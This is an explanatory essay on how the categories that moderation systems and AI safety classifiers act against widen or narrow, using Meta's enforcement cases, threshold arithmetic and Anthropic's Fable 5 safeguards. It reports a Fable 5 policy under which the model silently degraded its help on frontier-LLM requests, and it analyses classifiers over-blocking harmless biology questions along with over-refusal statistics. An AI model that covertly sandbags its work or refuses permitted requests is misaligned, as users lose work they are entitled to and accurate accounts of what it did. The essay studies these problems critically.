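# Scope creep in the categories an AI is told to act against

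## What it means for a target category to widen

Scope creep occurs when an automated system built to act against certain things gradually begins to act against others that its makers did not have in mind. Social media companies run such systems against hate speech and graphic violence, banks run them against fraud, and some police forces have used them to pick out places or people for attention. An AI agent may receive an instruction as loose as "counter misinformation". Each of these systems has a target category, the class of things or people it should act against, and a boundary, the line it draws in practice between that class and everything else. A category drifts, becoming wider or narrower, when its boundary moves without anyone deciding to move it.

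Several steps lie between a written rule and a deleted post. People label examples, a model trained on those labels scores new posts, a threshold turns the scores into decisions, an action follows, and the results go back into training. The category's boundary can shift at any of these steps while the wording of the rule stays the same.

### One video, from rule to removal

In the second week of November 2023, a user posted a video on Instagram showing the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless on the ground, and a caption in Arabic and English condemned the attack. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the video automatically. The user appealed to Meta, lost, and then appealed to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on Meta's moderation decisions bind the company. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, of December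 2023, documents most of the video's path through Meta's moderation process, and Meta's general descriptions of its systems explain much of the rest.

Meta's written standard on violent and graphic content banned videos of people or dead bodies in non-medical settings if they showed internal organs. It allowed images of a violent death only for adults and behind a warning screen. In the standard's statement of purpose, Meta promised more room for graphic material that people share to condemn or raise awareness of human-rights abuses, armed conflicts or terrorism.

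Labelled examples come next. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, learns from cases people have already judged. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a new model may start out with low confidence, human reviewers make the final call on doubtful items, and the model learns from thousands of those calls. So the reviewers supply the working definition of the category. The Oversight Board noted that Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of its "do not post" lines, and the line on internal organs did not let them apply a warning screen to awareness-raising posts. If the classifier's labels came from reviewers following these instructions, the model never learned the exception in the statement of purpose.

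The trained model gives each new post a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the post is to break the rule. A separate system then deletes the post, demotes it, sends it to a reviewer or leaves it alone. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a post as belonging to the target category. Graphic posts surged after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response, and Meta then lowered its thresholds for removing such content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. This made the system less likely to miss banned material and more likely to remove permitted material. Meta intended the change to be temporary but had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

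The video scored high enough for removal, and the system deleted it. The classifier's high confidence also decided the appeal, so no human reviewed the post at either stage, as the Oversight Board pointed out when announcing the decision.

Decisions like these can shape later ones. Meta (2024) reports that it uses every decision a reviewer makes to train its technology, and Meta (2022) describes a system that learns from millions of current posts and helps to pick its own training data. Meta also keeps banks of known items and acts automatically on anything that matches. When a system's decisions shape the data for its next decisions, they form a feedback loop, which can spread corrections as easily as mistakes. For example, when Meta reversed its decision on the Al-Shifa video, it put a copy in one of these banks so that identical videos would stay up behind a warning screen.

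Meta reversed its decision only after the Board had picked the case. It then said that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, and that even if it did, the post should have stayed up with a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. On 29 November, after restoring the post, Meta also amended the rule to make clear that it allowed images of the aftermath of a violent death as well as the moment of death.

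It is unclear how much the lowered threshold contributed. The Board wrote only that the change "may have" made matters worse. A score high enough to dismiss the appeal might also have been high enough to remove the post in September.

### Movement under a fixed rule

In another case from Meta, the boundary moved at the labelling stage. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence (the share of all cases that truly belong to the target category) of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples, and mentions no change to the rule. The new labels may well have been better than the old ones.

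A matching system also sets a boundary, through how close a match it requires. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a third image that looks almost identical but has two changed words that make the headline true. A system loose enough to catch the screenshot may also catch the accurate version. Bugs can move the boundary too. During the same quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives (flagged cases outside the target category) for what Meta calls a very brief period.

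Outsiders can see the first step of the pipeline much better than the others. Meta publishes a change log beside standards such as *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, so anyone can compare old wording with new. They have little to compare for the other steps. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

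### Drift and what resembles it

An outside observer can see only that a system now acts on something it used to leave alone, or on something it plainly should not, and drift is not the only thing that can explain either.

Sometimes the owner of a rule widens it on purpose. In March 2026 Meta gave notice that it would "remove QAnon and Antifa content when combined with content-level threat signals". QAnon is a right-wing conspiracy movement, and "antifa" is short for antifascism. The public notice did not define the signals. *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026), an Intercept article that drew on policy documents, reports that they include a stated plan to bring a weapon to an event, but also pictures of weapons, "military language" and references to past violence, including historic wars and battles. The Intercept observed that the rule, read literally,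 could cover a post comparing today's antifa with the antifascism of the Second World War. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* standard similarly treats references to election-related gatherings as removable when a signal of threatened violence accompanies them. The Intercept clearly thinks the antifa rule is a bad one, but Meta adopted it deliberately and announced the change. Wording this broad still leaves plenty of room for later drift, because a person or a model has to decide what counts as military language.

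A second possibility is that the world has changed and the system has rightly adapted. If drug sellers adopt a new code word and the system keeps looking only for the old one, the category in effect shrinks. Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its Community Standards "aren't changing", but its newer AI systems are meant to keep up with changes in slang, emoji meanings and scams. It reports that one of these systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had been catching. If those attempts were scams, the category the system acts against widened and now matches the rule more closely.

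New harms are harder to deal with because the existing wording may not cover them. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. In a 2026 case about AI-generated sexualised impersonation, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta add such material to its rule on adult sexual exploitation as a new signal that the person depicted had not consented. The Board was asking for a deliberate change to the rule in response to a harm that had already appeared.

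Some errors are constant, meaning that the category's boundary does not move. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The written rule made an exception for breast cancer awareness, but a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post after failing to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Nothing in the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, suggests that the classifier had ever handled such posts better. The Board remarked that where removal is fully automatic, content policies are "essentially embedded into code", and in this case the code lacked an exception that the written rule had. Meta later improved the detection of such text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*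 (2025), over one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent an additional 2,500 items to human reviewers that the earlier system would have removed. This change deliberately moved the boundary closer to the written rule.

The lowered thresholds of October 2023 are hard to classify because somebody at Meta chose the new numbers, knowing that mistakes would rise, but nobody decided that videos condemning a strike on a hospital belonged with the material Meta bans. The company disowned that result once the Board took it up. To the extent that the new thresholds caught such posts, the category drifted because of a decision about something else. This is probably more common than drift in which no one chose anything.

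### When widening is legitimate

Unease about this sort of expansion is older than machine learning. Soldiers and journalists speak of mission creep when an operation takes on aims beyond its original ones, and surveillance researchers speak of function creep when a database built for one purpose is used for another. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system is properly for. The term is pejorative, and Koops thinks this is useful because it helps people notice that what looked like steady growth was a change in kind, and signals that the change should be debated.

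In a 2016 paper on "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, had spread to cover new kinds of case and milder ones. He thought this change was inevitable and often well motivated, but that it risked treating everyday experience as pathology and encouraging a sense of victimhood. Categories in automated systems can widen in both ways. A lower threshold will often admit milder cases, and a model that generalises from its examples may admit new kinds.

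Haslam's ambivalence is the right starting point, because a category that never widened would soon be useless against people who adapt to it. The important question is whether the rule was meant to cover the new cases. The test is to show the people responsible for the rule some cases that the system flags now but would not have flagged before, and ask whether they meant to include them. New slang for an old drug trade passes this test. The posts that Meta's antifa rule covers also pass if the people responsible for it review them and stand by their inclusion.

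The suspension of the No Kings coalition's Instagram account fails the test of whether people meant the category to cover it. No Kings is an American protest movement, and Meta took its account down for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, during a day of action to encourage early voting. As Wallace reports, a Meta spokesman first pointed to unusually high rates of activity, then said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly acted against the account. The same month, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board criticised Meta for enforcing fraud-related policies against ad accounts linked to President Lula of Brazil during his re-election campaign. Neither episode shows by itself that a category had widened, since an old fault could have produced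 the same result. The test separates intended cases from unintended ones, but only a comparison over time can show that the unintended ones are new.

It has other limits. It doesn't show whether the rule is fair. It works only if someone looks, and Meta learned of the breast cancer error only because the Board took up the case. People who have grown used to a wider category may also come to believe they meant it from the start.

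### Why the share of wrong flags can rise when nothing has moved

Complaints about wrongful flags suggest drift more readily than any other evidence, but they can mislead. Recall and precision help explain why. Recall is the share of cases in the target category that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category.

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 items, and its system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the items outside the category. If prevalence is 1%, then 10,000 items belong to the category and the system catches 9,000 of them. It also flags 9,900 of the other 990,000, so a little under half of its flags are correct. Now suppose prevalence falls to 0.1% and the system stays the same.

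| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the category | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 900 |
| False positives | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | about 48% | about 8% |

In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small the innocent items so outnumber the rest that even a small *f* swamps the correct flags. In the right-hand column more than nine flags in ten are wrong, against about half in the left, and yet the system treats every item exactly as it did before. There was simply less of the real thing to find. (Scarcity can also change how human judges draw the line, which is a separate effect.)

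Prevalence does change in practice, at levels closer to those in the right-hand column. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the rise to real-world events. At such levels, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that most flagged items were innocent. To reach the precision of about 91% that Meta reports for Facebook, the system in the right-hand column could flag only about one in every 11,000 innocent items.

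A change in prevalence can hide drift as well as imitate it. Suppose prevalence climbs from its level in the right-hand column back to 1%, while the system goes from flagging 1% of innocent items to flagging 2%. False positives roughly double, to 19,800, but precision rises from 8% to 31%. Anyone watching precision alone would report an improvement. To see that the boundary had widened, they would have to run the same innocent items through the system at both dates and compare how many it flagged.

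## How the threshold for acting is set and moved

The arithmetic above took the system's false-positive rate as given. That rate depends on how well the classifier separates the target category from everything else, and on where the system's owner sets the threshold. The owner can change the threshold by editing one number, while improving the classifier takes time and new training data.

### What a threshold implies about costs

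Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing that number. Let *p* be the probability that a case belongs to the target category, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the case, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the system leaves the case alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

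(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a wrong flag. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is 9 times as harmful, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and if a miss is 99 times as harmful, it is 0.01. An owner who accepts the 9-to-1 ratio should flag even a post that is almost 90% likely to be innocent.

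Suppose a platform carries a million posts, and its classifier accurately estimates the probability that each one is harmful. It gives 1,000 posts a probability of 0.9, another 1,000 a probability of 0.5, 5,000 a probability of 0.2 and 40,000 a probability of 0.05. The rest are almost certainly harmless.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrong flag | Threshold | Posts flagged | Correct flags | False positives |
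|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 9 times | 0.10 | 7,000 | 2,400 | 4,600 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | 47,000 | 4,400 | 42,600 |

The classifier and the written rule are the same in every row. Only someone's opinion of how bad a miss would be has changed, yet the system acts against more than twenty times as many posts in the last row as in the first. It also catches about three times as many bad posts. But in moving from the second row to the third, the platform wrongly flags 19 more posts for each additional bad post it catches.

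The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a classifier gives 0.10 for posts that belong to the category only 2% of the time, an owner who meant to treat a miss as 9 times as bad as a wrong flag is in effect treating it as 49 times as bad. The rule also depends on estimates of how bad each error is, and these are mostly guesses. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm in leaving a student's biology question unanswered, let alone in giving some help towards a biological weapon. If a miss could be a million times as bad as a wrong flag, following the rule means flagging anything with a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the category, which in some subjects is nearly everything.

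C_FP also depends on what happens after a flag. A warning screen harms an innocent user less than a deletion does. If a platform finds a response that prevents the harm equally well but burdens innocent users half as much, a ratio of 9 becomes 18 and the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, which gives the platform a reason to flag more people.

### Why a miss weighs more than a wrong flag

The formula doesn't specify whose costs count, and whoever sets the threshold feels some costs much more than others. A miss that reaches the newspapers is a single event, perhaps with a victim, and the company has to answer for it, so the person setting the threshold raises C_FN. Wrong flags are spread across many people. Most of them don't know how many others were wrongly flagged, and many never complain. Because nobody adds up the wrong flags, even a thousand of them rarely lead that person to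 raise C_FP.

Taken alone, this account predicts that thresholds drop after each scandal and then stay down. The best-documented recent test, the history of one AI model's safeguards over five months of 2026, supports only part of that prediction.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "distillation" (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

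Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that were deliberately set to flag too much. They block a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. It also gives some protection against disguised requests, since a trick that gets slightly past the boundary may still reach only harmless material.

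Anthropic chose a low threshold for two reasons, one on each side of the formula's ratio. A miss does more harm when the model is more capable. The fallback also reduces the harm of a wrong flag, because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons. The company was no longer sure that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although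 Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Anthropic knew that the broad block would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

All of this was a deliberate change of the boundary, announced in advance. What happened next is closer to drift.

### One reported bypass

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

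Anthropic then reviewed the report and concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. Several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, which fell within the safety margin. If that is right, the miss did almost no harm to the world, because the same help was available elsewhere, but it left Anthropic without its leading product for more than two weeks.

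Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often.

This strongly supports the idea that a publicised miss lowers the threshold. A single report of a lapse that Anthropic thought minor moved the boundary within 18 days, and some of the harm fell on programmers who had nothing to do with the lapse. Still, Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling it minor, and the government may have judged it differently. The pressure was also much stronger than bad publicity, because the company could not sell the product until the matter was settled.

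A smaller episode from the same month shows why wrong flags can go uncounted. Fable 5's original documentation disclosed that the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, and make itself less useful without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, by the programmer Simon Willison, records the outcry and Anthropic's apology. The company kept the category but made the safeguard visible, so that these requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. The change matters for the threshold because users cannot report a wrong flag if they don't know that it made their answer worse.

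### How the boundary moved back

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to block and what to allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional research and drug development.

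Anthropic could have reduced fallbacks by raising the threshold alone, but a higher threshold lets through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Better rules and retraining can, in principle, remove wrong flags without adding misses. The company checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (material with both beneficial and dangerous uses). It published no before-and-after figure for recall, so outsiders cannot tell whether the narrowing caused the classifier to miss more harmful requests.

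The next model, Claude Fable 5.1, was released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with it, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Yet it also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The decrease is partly due to a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

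*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by the developer paddo (2026), collects the figures from Anthropic's launch page. The cyber safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests, and the biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on benign questions. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, since the system card describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

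The launch page also gave a rough indication of how much wrong flags lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened, although, as paddo points out, none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points.

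Most of these numbers would also change if users stopped asking questions they expected the system to block. One test in the system card avoids this problem. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with older Claude models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many each newer system would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5. Both were tested on the same requests, so the difference comes from the boundary. However, the language model labeled the sessions using Anthropic's own policy, and another company might define "purely defensive" differently.

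The same document shows that Claude Sonnet 5's looser safeguards blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but did not catch every forbidden attempt to find flaws in compiled programs.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 55% refers to all blocked requests, so it cannot be combined with the earlier 60%, which refers to wrongly blocked requests.

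Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that strong safeguards remain in place for cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations in both fields can apply to use Mythos instead through expanded programmes. Separate access makes sense under the cost rule because a vetted laboratory is less likely than an anonymous user to be planning an attack, and it loses more when a classifier blocks its work. The same request can therefore deserve different treatment depending on who sends it.

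Anthropic widened the boundary in June and then narrowed it at least twice, but narrowing took longer than widening. Anthropic responded to one reported miss in 18 days, while relief took two months for biology users and, for programmers, about nine weeks after the June classifier. Some of that delay is technical, because it is easier to block one more pattern than to learn which of thousands of similar requests are harmless. Conditions for correcting wrong flags were also unusually good in this case, because paying customers could see most of them, Anthropic was counting them, and it had promised at launch to reduce them.

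### Blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model

A chatbot may fail to help with a harmless request because the model declines, due to its training or instructions, or because a separate classifier blocks the request before the model answers. Researchers call the first over-refusal. The distinction matters for claims about drift because a company can retune a classifier without changing the model.

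The system card reports the models' refusals with no classifiers running. Anthropic tested the models in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless ones about sensitive subjects. It ran each test once with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before a conversation) and once with the prompt it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt | The same, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | The same, claude.ai prompt |
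|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The claude.ai prompt makes every model safer on harmful requests but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for refusal would have the same effect, and here a page of instructions is enough to produce it.

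The changes in safety and over-refusal cannot be compared directly without accounting for how common harmful and harmless requests are. With the prompt, Fable 5.1's safety rate rises by nearly five percentage points and its over-refusal rate by a third of a point. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that the test rates hold. In a million requests, the prompt would lead the model to handle about 49 more harmful ones safely and to refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones. The figure of 3,400 is an overestimate, because most ordinary requests are much less sensitive than the ones in the test.

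The classifiers around the model can behave quite differently. An undated outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%. They blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics and none of the 15 on computer security, but all 15 in high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine.

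The sample is small, so 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The difference between high-school biology and virology could well be chance, but the difference between biology and philosophy is too large for that. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average over all sessions can hide a much higher rate for people who ask mostly about biology, such as biology teachers.

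These blocks were false positives if the target category is dangerous biology, but they were correct under the rule Anthropic was applying at launch, which covered almost all biology.

Tests that count only the model's refusals would have missed all this, including the classifier that blocked questions about giraffes in summer 2026. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks. It found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", meaning that the models rarely refused harmless prompts and had little room left to improve. Jordan recorded classifier blocks separately, because nothing a user says later in the conversation can change them.

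Good scores on familiar tests may also overstate how safe models are. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts because average scores on some fixed safety tests had reached 99%. On the new harmful prompts, safety within Google's Gemma 3 family fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 on the fixed tests. They also found that safety and over-refusal were strongly linked, which would be expected if both depend largely on a model's general caution.

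The threshold varies even within one model. Jordan used 60 borderline questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, and kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly, 65.8% after refusing a more extreme version of the same question, and 10.8% after answering a harmless factual question on the topic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often after refusing the extreme version, dropping from 24.7% to 1.7%. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model.

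The measured threshold is also specific to the date of the test, because eight of the nine models in that experiment can change without a change of name. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point about Fable 5 scores measured with the classifiers on, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

### When platforms chose to remove more

Social media companies faced the same trade-off earlier and on a much larger scale. When the COVID-19 pandemic sent many of YouTube's human reviewers home in 2020, the company could either leave more banned videos up or let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. It chose the second. It took down over 11 million videos in the second quarter, about twice as many as in the first quarter. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

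YouTube reported in August 2020 that uploaders had contested fewer than 3% of removals during the period, but that it had reinstated about half of the contested videos, up from a quarter in the previous three months. Removals and appeals had both roughly doubled, so the share of people who appealed had hardly changed. The rise in successful appeals is therefore decent evidence that the boundary had widened, and YouTube's own admission confirms it. The company began bringing human reviewers back that autumn.

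YouTube made this decision because it had lost the people who used to handle doubtful cases, not because of a publicised miss. Without them, it had to default to either removing that content or leaving it up. The decision still fits the asymmetry, since YouTube chose to risk wrong removals rather than misses.

Meta's decision to lower its thresholds during the surge of graphic posts in October 2023 is a more mixed case. If the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, a surge alone is no reason to lower it. When more posts break the rules, an accurate classifier gives more posts a high probability, and the same threshold catches them. Meta may instead have thought each miss more harmful in wartime, or feared that a model trained in quieter months was underestimating the probabilities. Either reason would justify a temporary change, but neither explains why the thresholds were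 still down in December, by which time the Oversight Board knew that posts had been wrongly removed as a result.

### What precision and appeal figures can show

Meta first published a worldwide measure of wrong removals for the third quarter of 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) gives a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also states that Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and less than 0.1% wrongly. These are largely the same fact with different denominators. If a platform removes 1% of its posts and a tenth of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes one post in a thousand, which sounds better than one removal in ten. Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and a ceiling of 0.1% allows up to a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion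 items.

A first measurement gives a level but can't show a change. For the following quarter, Meta reported a steady rate of mistakes, apart from the brief bug, and its 2026 precision figure for Facebook, about 91%, is close to the 2025 figure. This is some evidence against a large change in the threshold, but it is weaker than it looks because precision is averaged over all removals, including many easy ones. In the invented example above, the system with a threshold of 0.50 has a precision of 70%, although half of the posts at its boundary are innocent. A platform that removes a lot of obvious spam could lower its threshold for political speech with little effect on its average precision.

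The figures also depend on who decides which removals were correct. For example, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity rose when the company retrained its reviewers.

Language models are now taking over some of this judging. In late 2025 Meta reported that in one test its latest models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts impersonating celebrities, a common scam tactic. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and reduce human review where they could do the work. By March 2026 Meta was also using AI to help measure the prevalence of banned content. If similar models remove posts and check the removals, they may have the same blind spots, which the published figures would not reveal.

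Meta has claimed that its newer systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. That figure combines misses with wrong removals. Suppose human reviewers make 100 errors (50 misses and 50 wrong removals) and a new system makes 87 (17 misses and 70 wrong removals). The new system makes 13% fewer errors but wrongly removes 40% more posts. Nothing public indicates that Meta's systems behave this way, but the 13% figure does not rule it out. A single prominent error, such as the No Kings suspension, does not settle the question either.

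The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many of those decisions they reverse. These figures are an unreliable check on how often platforms are wrong, because people who appeal are a selected group. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 wronged users and 10 others appeal, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 67% of the appealed decisions. If it then makes appealing easier, so that 40 wronged users and 60 others appeal, the reversal rate drops to 40%, even though the removals are the same.

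A low reversal rate may also mean that the appeals process is poor. The rejected Al-Shifa appeal, which no human reviewed, would have counted as an upheld decision. Reversal rates are more informative when the share of people appealing stays steady and someone independent of the original decision hears the appeals. YouTube's 2020 figures met the first condition.

### Meta's retreat of 2025

Platforms have raised their thresholds as well. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal content and the most serious violations, rely more on user reports for the rest, and require much higher confidence before removing a post. That spring it reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. It later said that the decline had continued into the third quarter, while the prevalence of violating content held steady in most problem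 areas. Meta was also reviewing accounts banned under its policy on dangerous organisations, partly to check that it was not still enforcing rules that no longer existed.

These results suggest that under the old thresholds Meta removed many innocent posts for little benefit, but only if it measured prevalence the same way throughout. That is doubtful, because it retrained its reviewers. Meta also kept making adjustments after it raised the thresholds. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributed to changes in its detection technology.

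Wrong flags seem to affect policy more when the people flagged have powerful political allies. American conservatives had complained for years that Meta removed too much of their speech, and the company retreated two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. By then many separate removals had become a single political grievance, with leaders who could hold the company to account. People whose posts about Gaza disappeared in 2023 could appeal to the Oversight Board, but it could take up only a few of their cases.

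## How judges' standards shift when cases become rare

The boundary can also move while the threshold stays the same if the people who label the training examples change their standard. Psychologists have found that people sometimes do this, against their own intentions, when what they are looking for becomes rare.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), ran seven experiments on Harvard students. In the first, 21 students each looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

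For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue half of the scale. One group kept seeing this mixture. For the other group, the researchers cut the share of blue dots to 40%, then 28%, 16% and finally 6%, where it stayed for the last 650 dots. By the end, students in the second group had begun to call some dots from the middle of the scale blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers at the end matched their answers at the start, so tiredness and practice cannot explain the second group's shift.

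The other six studies varied the procedure or the material.

| Study | Students | Judgements each | Share of target cases | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | Students heard that the share might vary |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | Firm warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | Instruction to stay consistent, with or without a bonus |
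| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | Sudden drop for some, gradual for others |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | 6% to 50% | Blue dots became more common |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | 50% to 6% | "Is this person a threat?" |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | 33% to 4% | "Should this study go ahead?" |

Judges widened the category every time its members became rare. The warning did not prevent this, and a sudden drop had about the same effect as a gradual one. In the fifth study, judges narrowed the category when blue dots became more common.

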